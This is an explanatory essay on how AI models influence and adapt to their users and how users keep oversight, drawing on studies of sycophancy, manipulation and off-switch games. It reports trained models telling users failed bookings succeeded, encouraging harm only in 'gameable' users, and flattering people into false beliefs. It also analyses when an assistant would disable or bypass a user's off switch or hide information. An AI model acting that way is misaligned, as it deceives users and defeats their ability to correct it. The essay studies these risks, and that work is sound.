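In the riggable case, a child who maximises reward asks the mother. Suppose that asking her loses the child 1 point, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 beats the 1 available after asking the father. The child therefore accepts a guaranteed loss by both standards in order to choose which one applies: 9 instead of 10 if judged as a banker, and 0 instead of 1 if judged as a doctor.

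A machine may also avoid learning which goal is right. Armstrong and colleagues trained a simulated robot in a small grid with money in one square, a stethoscope in another, and parents it could ask which career to pursue. Both parents would have said "doctor". Until it asked, the robot treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it expected half of the 10 points for taking the money, or 4.9 after a small penalty for moving. It could have earned less than 1 point after asking, so it didn't ask. Scored as a doctor, the career both parents would have chosen, it got −0.1.

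Being unriggable is not always enough. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white or black after a coin toss and earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn the point if its opponent wins instead. The chance that it will earn the point for a white win is still one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program makes the swap.

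The booking assistant from the first section avoids all this as long as the user's weight is fixed and the assistant's model of the user is correct. It began with a 25% belief that the weight was 0.8. With β = 5, it should expect a 48% chance that the user picks the direct flight, which would raise the belief to about 45%, and a 52% chance that the user picks the connection, which would lower it to about 7%. Weighted by those chances, its average belief afterward is still 25%. Asking about other flights could make the assistant better informed, but it couldn't raise, on average, the assistant's belief that the user is thrifty. This protection disappears when the assistant's offers can change the weight.

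#### The cost of ruling influence out

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. Suppose a machine is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. It can write its own. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, writing its own achieves nothing. In the grid test, a robot using this method went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

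A booking assistant built this way would aim at the weight the user would have had if they had never used it. This resembles natural shifts reward and has the same drawback. If the assistant's accurate advice showed the user that a certain layover was pleasant, the assistant would keep booking as if the user had never received that advice. It would also have to guess what the user would have wanted without its influence, because it can observe the user only after affecting them.

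Two-way alignment depends on users correcting the machine as it runs, which conflicts more directly with making its learning process unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) sees the greater danger in fixing values permanently, arguing that a description of human values becomes unsafe once it stops updating in response to the people and systems it governs. The argument is philosophical and does not establish that a process that keeps updating would be safe from manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" and still easy to modify.

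### Would the user endorse the change?

If the machine can't avoid influencing people, perhaps it should bring about only changes they would endorse on reflection. Kanwal and Tran (2026) include this among their conditions for acceptable influence in *Constructive Alignment*, which treats alignment as the problem of governing how a person's preferences develop over time. They also want that development to be well informed and protected from manipulation.

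If a user's values change, it is hard to decide when to ask what they want. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who wants help with eating healthily and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to keep to her plan. In the end Alice eats fast food without guilt and approves of an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

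Asking only the later Alice repeats the mistake of final reward, because the assistant's influence shaped the values she would use to judge it. Asking only the earlier Alice risks lock-in. Requiring both to agree would protect her from this assistant, but it would also forbid changes that people resist beforehand and are rightly glad of later, such as giving up smoking.

It would be better to ask a person who is calm, fully informed and free of the machine's influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers have long proposed such ideal judges, but that nobody can be put in that position. Spizzirri adds that explicit consent may not be independent evidence either, because an assistant can build so much trust that users approve actions they would otherwise have refused.

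More modestly, a booking assistant could show the user that their choices now imply a weight of 0.7, down from 0.8, and that seven of the last ten searches listed no direct flights. The user could then decide whether to keep the new weight or go back. This would not produce an ideal judge, but it would help people who have gradually grown used to layovers and may not realise that their standards have changed. It depends on the assistant describing its own influence honestly.

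### What could make influence legitimate?

Carroll and colleagues compare Bob's case with another that has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want while tired (−100) but does want once she is energised (+100). Many people who object to what happens to Bob would think this nudge was fine. But because the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the rewards and how they change can recommend influencing Diana but not Bob.

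So a test of legitimacy has to use information that isn't in the numbers. One candidate is how the change came about. In the drift example, the user's weight could fall from 0.8 to 0.7 because the assistant accurately described what the savings would pay for, or because it hid the direct flights. Only hiding the flights looks like manipulation, even though the numbers are the same in both cases.

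People already make such distinctions. Kanwal and Tran note that schools deliberately cultivate fairness and self-control, that public health programmes try to change preferences formed by addiction or misinformation, and that bioethicists separate a patient's autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. These practices accept some influence on people's preferences, but they let someone else decide that a preference is distorted, so they rely on institutions that people can challenge. A private assistant that decided its user's taste for direct flights was distorted would not face the same scrutiny.

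Developers could ban particular methods, such as lying or hiding options, without deciding which values are best. This seems more workable than ranking a person's earlier and later selves, but it leaves a lot of room for influence. An assistant that says only true things can still choose which ones to mention, and an assistant that lists every flight has to put one of them first. The more effectively an assistant optimises, the more it could influence the user through methods that each look innocent on their own.

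### What if there was no earlier value to recover?

All these proposals assume that the user had definite values before the machine affected them. Kanwal and Tran argue that this is often false, because people construct preferences while choosing. They cite evidence that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate, and that stated preferences depend on whether researchers ask people to choose, rate or price the options. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it. On this view, asking people about a preference also influences it.

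The 0.8 in the drift example may then depend partly on how the assistant first asked. If it had opened with a question about budgets, the user might have started at 0.6. Initial reward would therefore preserve a weight that the assistant had already influenced. The counterfactual method would have a similar problem, since a user who had never met the assistant might never have weighed time against money this way and so would have no weight to report.

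This objection is stronger for some values than for others. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, which are comparatively stable. They also report that choosing changes preferences most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. A traveller may have no settled view on a two-hour layover in Zurich but firmly want to be home for a daughter's birthday. An assistant that made the traveller indifferent to missing the birthday would have changed a wish the traveller held before the conversation.

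The distinction also helps when a user's values only appear to change. Suppose the traveller chose direct flights in order to arrive rested, and then discovers that a connection with a few hours in an airport hotel works just as well. They now give less weight to travel time, but their goal is the same. An assistant that tracked the goal could adopt the new weight and still serve what the traveller wanted. But the assistant should not always follow the deeper layer, because someone who values hard work above all may still be right to want a holiday.

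If some preferences form only during a conversation with the machine, designers cannot judge the machine solely by how accurately it matches what the user already wanted. They also have to judge the conversation, for example whether the user saw a fair range of options and could easily change their mind.

### Acceptable without being optimal

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive best answer when values change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other tolerably well without a theory of which self should have authority. They also compare the problem to voting. Impossibility theorems show that no method of combining preferences has every desirable property, yet societies still hold elections.

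An assistant that acts only where all the user's possible selves agree will often be of little use, but one that does more must rely on someone's judgement about which changes are good, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong. How cautious developers should make an assistant probably depends on the stakes. If a user's seat preferences drift, the assistant could follow their current choices with little harm. With diet, politics or religious belief, there is more reason to hold back and to let the user reverse a change easily.

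The comparison with human helpers is limited because a machine may have been trained on millions of conversations to find out which arguments work, while a friend who talks someone into cheaper flights usually hasn't. Carroll and colleagues also warn that companies will develop these systems under economic pressures that often conflict with users' well-being. For example, a booking company that earns more from connecting flights would have a reason to treat users' growing preference for them as acceptable.

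## What do assistants that adapt to their users do to those users?

In the drift example, the assistant's estimate and the user's weight moved towards each other at the same time. Studies of real language models usually measure only one of these movements. Even evidence of both wouldn't show that each strengthens the other. For example, a chatbot might flatter everyone to the same degree for years, while its users become slightly surer of themselves and then change no further.

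### Does the machine move towards the user?

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

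Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply scores higher when 0.4w exceeds 0.2(1 − w), or when w is above one third. At a weight of 0.2, the candid reply still scores higher. But if a second change that also favours flattery brings the combined weight to 0.4, training starts to reward flattery over candour, even though testing either change alone would have found nothing wrong.

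Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations that decided the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the users in the test liked the model. The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same approval that the new signal rewarded. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

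This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company doesn't say how much each change contributed. The model also adapted to users in general, because the ratings were pooled. Memory of earlier conversations could let an assistant adapt to one person. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect.

#### Training on simulated users

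Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training on ratings can teach one model to treat different users differently. They had other language models play users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and rate its replies. They then trained Llama on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process with the updated model.

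In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error the user can't see. Simulated users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

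In another scenario, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Williams and colleagues made some of these users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Average ratings can easily hide harmful encouragement that only a few users reward. Suppose it raises a gameable user's rating from 0.2 to 0.9. If 2% of users are gameable, the average rating rises by only 0.014, which a small A/B test would probably miss. Training still favours the behaviour, because it doesn't lower ratings from the other 98%.

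The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy scenario, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking scenario, this stopped the false reports of success but led the assistant to steer more users away from booking.

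The study used only simulated users, deliberately written to reward bad behaviour, so it shows that this kind of training can produce such behaviour in a model, not how often it does so in products. The models were small by current standards, although the same pattern appeared in versions of Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, but training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not make the behaviour significantly worse.

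#### How often commercial models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models from several companies endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action in 39% of the replies that took a clear side. The models' average rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points. The median model took a clear side in only 885 of 3,027 replies, and the rest were not counted.

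The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. A model answering at random would have scored about the same, so this result is clearer evidence of disagreement with the forum than of bias towards the user. The advice questions are better evidence of bias because the researchers did not select them for negative verdicts.

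These rates describe the models' general leaning, not a change during a conversation. The museum study is a small example of such a change, in which GPT-4o's tone followed that of the visitors writing with it.

### Does the user move towards the machine?

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how sycophantic replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. Afterwards, all participants rated on seven-point scales how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

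| | Imagined dispute, varying the reply's style | Imagined dispute, varying its supposed author | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Effect on willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling participants that a person had written the reply detectably changed either judgement. A "written by AI" label may therefore offer little protection. The effects were stronger among participants who considered the adviser more objective.

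It is unclear, though, which kind of reply changed people's judgments. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report instructing one live-chat model to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral model, and participants gave their ratings only after the conversation, so the one-point gap could mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. The experiment still shows that eight rounds with a chatbot can affect how people judge their own conduct.

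If flattery had an effect, it would have strengthened a view that many participants already held, so the machine would not have needed to introduce any values of its own. The study also measured participants' intentions, not whether they later apologised.

People preferred the sycophantic model. In the live chat, they rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Developers who train models on users' approval would therefore reinforce the behaviour that affected users' judgement.

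#### A change measured within the same people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured people's judgements before and while they interacted with a machine. Participants saw sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the average expression in the set was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

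One group first judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them sad. They then judged 300 more, and after each answer they saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. The system was biased and labeled about 65% of sets sad. When its answer differed from theirs, they switched to it about a third of the time.

More importantly, their first answers also changed, even though they gave them before seeing the system's answers for the same faces. They called 50.7% of the sets of faces sad in the first block of trials with the system and 61.4% in the last. People had picked up the bias and were applying it to new faces.

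The effect depended on both the actual source of the answers and what people believed it to be. People who saw other people's answers did not become more biased over time, and those who believed that the AI's answers came from a person ended up less biased than those who knew the source. Glickman and Sharot also report that people's judgement improved when they worked with an accurate system, so willingness to learn from a machine can help or harm, depending on whether the machine is right.

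Quick judgements of unfamiliar faces are probably easier to shift than people's views of their own marriages. In the museum study, visitors' tone did not reliably follow the model's, so people don't pick up everything a machine does.

### How a slight bias grows inside a machine

The AI system in the face experiment learned its bias from people. Fifty earlier participants had called 53% of the sets sad, a small but significant error. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on the participants' 5,000 answers. When shown new faces, the network called 65% of the sets sad.

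The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it was trained on were noisy. When the labels are only weakly related to the faces, the network can improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer. Suppose the labels are random, except that 53% are "sad". A network that answers "sad" 53% of the time will match about 50.2% of the labels, while one that always answers "sad" will match 53%. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on such labels, it called every set of faces sad. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same 3% bias, its bias stayed at 3%.

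The same reasoning should apply to ratings of chatbot replies. Suppose raters can hardly tell two replies apart but pick the more flattering one 53% of the time. A reward model that assumes noisily rational choice with β = 1 will score the flattering reply only 0.12 points higher, but a language model trained to maximise that score without any constraint will give the flattering reply every time.

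People did not exaggerate the bias in this way. When a second group of participants learned from the first group's answers, they called 54.8% of the sets sad, not significantly more than the first group did.

Glickman and Sharot call their result a feedback loop, but their experiment tested each step in turn. The network learned its bias from one group and passed it on to another, and the researchers did not retrain it on the second group's answers. Another round might have made both the network and the people more biased. People's own corrections might also have limited the increase, since the first group's bias fell from 56.7% "sad" answers in the first block to 51.9% in the later ones without any help.

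### How could an agreeable chatbot produce a false belief?

Journalists and support groups have described people who came to believe extraordinary things during long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mentions an accountant who became convinced he was trapped in a false universe, and nearly 300 cases collected by one organisation. Such reports cannot show how common the problem is, or whether these people would have become deluded anyway, so Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could cause such delusions.

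The user in the model wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are dangerous. In fact it is false. The user starts with a 50% belief in it, and each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the false claim with probability 2/5.
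3. With probability π, the chatbot gives a sycophantic reply, reporting whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it honestly.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

A "naive" user assumes that every reply is honest and impartial, so each reply multiplies the user's odds for the side it supports by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5. The user becomes 99% sure of the false claim once they have seen 12 more replies for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, this happens by chance in fewer than 1% of conversations.

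Sycophancy makes the assistant's next reply depend on what the user already believes. The table uses these rules to calculate the probability that the next reply supports the false claim.

| User's belief in the false claim | Impartial chatbot | Sycophantic 80% of the time | Sycophantic 80% of the time, but reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 16% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% | 48% | 40% |
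| 60% | 40% | 56% | 44% |
| 90% | 40% | 80% | 55% |

The impartial chatbot's evidence tends to move users back towards the truth, whatever they currently believe. The sycophantic chatbot's replies tend to push users further into error once their belief in the false claim exceeds 52.5%. A single misleading reply at the start is enough to cross that threshold, because it raises the user's belief from 50% to 60%. But users who happen to lean towards the truth become sure of it faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the impartial one.

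Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. Even at π = 0.1, significantly more naive users reached 99% confidence in the false claim than with an impartial chatbot. At π = 1, half reached it, because the evidence no longer had any effect and the first opinion they voiced decided the outcome. A chatbot that made things up at random, without regard to the user's opinion, misled fewer users at every value of π.

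#### Would honesty or a warning help?

One possible remedy is to let the chatbot report only true facts. A sycophantic chatbot can still choose between its two pieces of evidence, and at least one supports the false claim 64% of the time. In the simulations, this rule reduced the number of people misled but did not remove the problem. In the 80% example, the rule raises the tipping point from 52.5% to 76%.

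The other remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues simulated an "informed" user who knows how the chatbot works and uses its replies to estimate both π and whether the claim is true. Far fewer of these users were misled. When the chatbot could invent evidence, the risk was significantly raised only when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, because users quickly noticed a chatbot that nearly always agreed and stopped trusting it. A chatbot limited to true facts misled more of the informed users than one that invented evidence, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

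Bayes' rule limits how often an informed user can be misled. A user who starts at 50% and has a correct model of the chatbot will reach 99% confidence in a false claim in at most one of 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they initially thought equally likely. This limit does not apply to a naive user. The "ideal Bayesian" of the title can therefore be badly misled only by starting with a wrong model of the chatbot. The informed user's remaining risk is small, but it could still affect many people if hundreds of millions use the product.

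#### What the model leaves out

The chatbot in this model does not learn, so its rate of sycophancy stays fixed and only the side it takes changes. The user also hears from no one else. If they came across one impartial fact from another source after each reply, the tipping point in the 80% example would rise from 52.5% to 65%, and with a chatbot limited to true facts it would disappear. This fits the common worry about people who withdraw from friends and family while they talk to a chatbot.

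In the model, every reply also counts as new and equally strong evidence on a single yes-or-no question. Real people may get bored, check a claim or notice that an argument is being repeated. They may also reason less carefully than Bayes' rule requires, or want the claim to be true. The simulations show that sycophancy is enough to produce false certainty under these assumptions, but they do not estimate how often this happens to real users.

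### What turned up in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the machine's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or did next.

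Language models read the conversations instead of people, to protect users' privacy. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
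| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs of a distorted value judgement | None found |

The first figure is about one conversation in 1,300. The risk was concentrated in personal topics. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development.

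Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual harm are probably too low, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't return to the same conversation to say so. The figures could also be too high, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000 could account for most of the 0.076%. The researchers found that more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of human ratings, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the study used an Anthropic model to rate conversations with Anthropic's own product.

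The scale also records only harm. A conversation in which the assistant talked someone out of a conspiracy theory would get the same "none" rating as one about a recipe. The study therefore can't show whether these conversations left people better or worse informed overall.

#### Words that were not the user's own

Some of the harm came from messages the assistant wrote for users. Users asked it what to say to partners, relatives and former partners, sent its drafts, and later said the words hadn't sounded like them. In these cases the users' values may not have changed, but the messages didn't express those values, and users noticed only after sending them.

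#### Signs of a loop, and a missing link

In the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement, and invented facts were rare. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and in most cases the distortion grew during the conversation. This pattern resembles Chandra and colleagues' model, especially the version in which the chatbot misleads without inventing facts. Conversations about value judgements and personal decisions were mostly stable, with people returning for more of the same kind of help.

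Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values.

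Training on these ratings would reward some of the harm. Sharma and colleagues tested for this in a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated up to 32 replies to each, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers, so this reward model neither amplified nor corrected the problem.

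The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. A strengthening loop could produce this rise, but so could a change in who leaves ratings, or users becoming more comfortable discussing their problems. A shift towards riskier topics does not fully explain it, since the rates also rose within those topics.

### Who was followed, and for how long?

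None of these studies observed a loop directly. To do that, researchers would have to repeatedly measure both the same people and the machine they use while each responds to the other.

| Source | Did the machine change? | Did people change? | How long each person was followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, through training | Not measured | Not followed |
| Williams and colleagues | Yes, through training | Simulated users only | One or two turns |
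| Cheng and colleagues | No | Yes, compared between groups | One reply or one conversation |
| Glickman and Sharot | Trained once, on other people's answers | Yes, measured repeatedly | 450 judgements |
| Chandra and colleagues | Only in which side it took | Simulated users only | 100 rounds |
| Sharma and colleagues | Not measured separately | Signs in the transcript | One conversation |

Glickman and Sharot came closest to measuring how people change, because they could compare each person's later judgements with their earlier ones. Sharma and colleagues observed real exchanges in which both sides responded to each other, but they could not tell whether a user came back the next day with a stronger belief or had forgotten the matter.

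## Does the process still work when the machine knows more than the user?

Users who had picked up false beliefs from a chatbot tended to rate those conversations well, yet two-way alignment relies on users to notice what a machine has got wrong. That works only if four conditions hold:

- the machine pursues only the user's reward;
- the user can judge the actions the machine proposes;
- the machine reports its estimate truthfully;
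- the machine's model of the user is roughly right.

### Why would a machine let the user stop it?

A machine that pursues only the user's reward has a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out how strong that reason is. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to the user is U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the user to allow it or switch the robot off. The user knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it.

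Suppose a booking assistant is about to buy a non-refundable ticket. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the ticket is worth 1 to the user and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Buying at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the assistant waits, a user who always judges correctly will allow the good purchase and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6. The gain from waiting is 0.4. In general, with such a user, the gain is

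Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The first term is the value waiting adds over switching off, and the second is the value it adds over acting at once. Neither can be negative, and both are positive as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Real users make mistakes, so suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, and the assistant believes with probability p (at least 0.5) that the ticket is good. Waiting for the user's answer is then worth p − e and buying at once is worth 2p − 1, so the gain from waiting is (1 − p) − e. Since 1 − p is the chance that the assistant is wrong, it gains by waiting only if the user is less likely to be wrong than it is.

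| Assistant's confidence | User never errs | User errs 10% of the time | User errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

Ignoring the user is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

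Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the user allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and P(C) is the chance that the user overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike. The first grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the user's decisions follow the action's value.

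This is awkward for two-way alignment, which aims to reduce that uncertainty. With a perfectly rational user and μ = 0.5, the gain from waiting is about 0.20 when σ = 1 but only 0.002 when σ = 0.25. Little is lost if the machine's confidence is justified, but if it is misplaced, the machine stops waiting for the user's input when the user most needs to correct it.

Designers can't solve this by keeping the machine permanently unsure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will keep deferring and be too inefficient to help. The result also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the user's decision. A machine with access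 to the user's emails, for example, might disable the switch, read them, and then decide for itself.

A second goal also weakens the assistant's incentive to let the user stop it. Suppose it earns 0.3 for every completed booking. It still gains by letting the user stop a purchase that would leave them worse off by 1. But if a bad purchase would leave the user worse off by only 0.2, the assistant comes out 0.1 ahead by making it, and has a reason to buy before the user can object. Sensible behaviour by the user won't reliably prevent this, since people in Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment responded well to every rule they faced and still ended up near the machine's optimum.

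### When each side sees something different

The user in the off-switch game knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the shared reward and a perfectly rational user.

In the main example, a user wants to delete some files, and an assistant has obtained code to do it. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

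| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the user stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so the user allows it. The expected reward is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The expected reward is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well. So even an assistant that shares the user's goal should sometimes bypass a perfectly rational user. In this example, it would even run legacy code on version 2.0, which the user would have stopped had they known it was legacy. If the two could share what they know, they would run the code only where it works, for an expected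 reward of 2.

When one side knows everything the other knows, it can make every decision without any loss. When neither does, giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less often, rather than more often as intended. In a variant with three versions of the operating system and two types of code, the assistant should always ask first if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the user sees the full number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking. The extra digit lets the pair run the code in every case except the one with a loss of 5, but only if the assistant asks less often.

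Better communication can also make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an assistant that always waits for the user's decision almost never waits once it is allowed one additional message. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, however, there is always an optimal arrangement in which it leaves the decision to the user.

Garber and colleagues argue that behaviour can be worrying even when, by construction, it earns the user the most reward. The reward function may not capture everything the person cares about, such as having the final say over their own files. Their examples cover a single round in which asking the user carries no penalty, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

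### Why a helpful machine might hide information

A machine can also weaken the user's judgement by controlling what the user sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a machine with the right goal would ever do this.

An assistant with the user's goal would often reveal its own failures. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software on a remote computer that has its log turned off. The installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user declines and gets 0. If the assistant turns the log on first, the user runs the experiment only after a successful installation, for an average of 0.5. By contrast, the model that Williams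 and colleagues trained on ratings learned to hide booking errors.

When the assistant knows something the user doesn't, it can help by removing some of the user's options. Suppose the user has a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which work with the user's other software. If the assistant can only remove items from the list, it should remove the versions that won't work. If two of the five versions work, a user who picks at random succeeds 40% of the time with the full list and every time with the shortened one.

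Emmons and colleagues call this observation interference, because a shortened list on its own carries less information than the full one. But a user who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the shortened list, since every version left on it works. Emmons and colleagues prove that a user who knows the assistant's policy can form well-calibrated beliefs even when the assistant hides information, although those beliefs may be less certain. The user therefore needs to know how the machine selects information as well as what it estimates. For example, a booking assistant might have left out connections that are too tight to make, or direct flights that earn its owner less, and the user can't tell which from the short list alone.

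An assistant that can communicate freely never needs to hide anything to pass on what it knows. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this removes the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

They also identify two other reasons for a well-meaning machine to interfere. One is to find out what the user wants. In their example, a user chooses between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant makes one appear to specialise in graphics processors so that the user's choice reveals a preference that matters for later jobs. This seems harder to defend than shortening a list, because the user is choosing based on false information. The machine no longer has this reason to interfere if both sides can communicate freely.

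The other reason is that users make mistakes. Suppose a user must pick one of two settings, where the wrong one is worth 0 and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary reveals only which setting is right, so the user expects it to be worth 4. A full manual also reveals how much it is worth. For a noisily rational user with β = 1, the summary gives an average reward of about 3.93 and the manual 3.86, because a user who learns that the right setting is worth only 1 will pick the wrong one 27% of the time. This result may come from the formula rather than from how people behave, since someone who has just read which setting is right is unlikely to choose the other one that often just because little is at stake.

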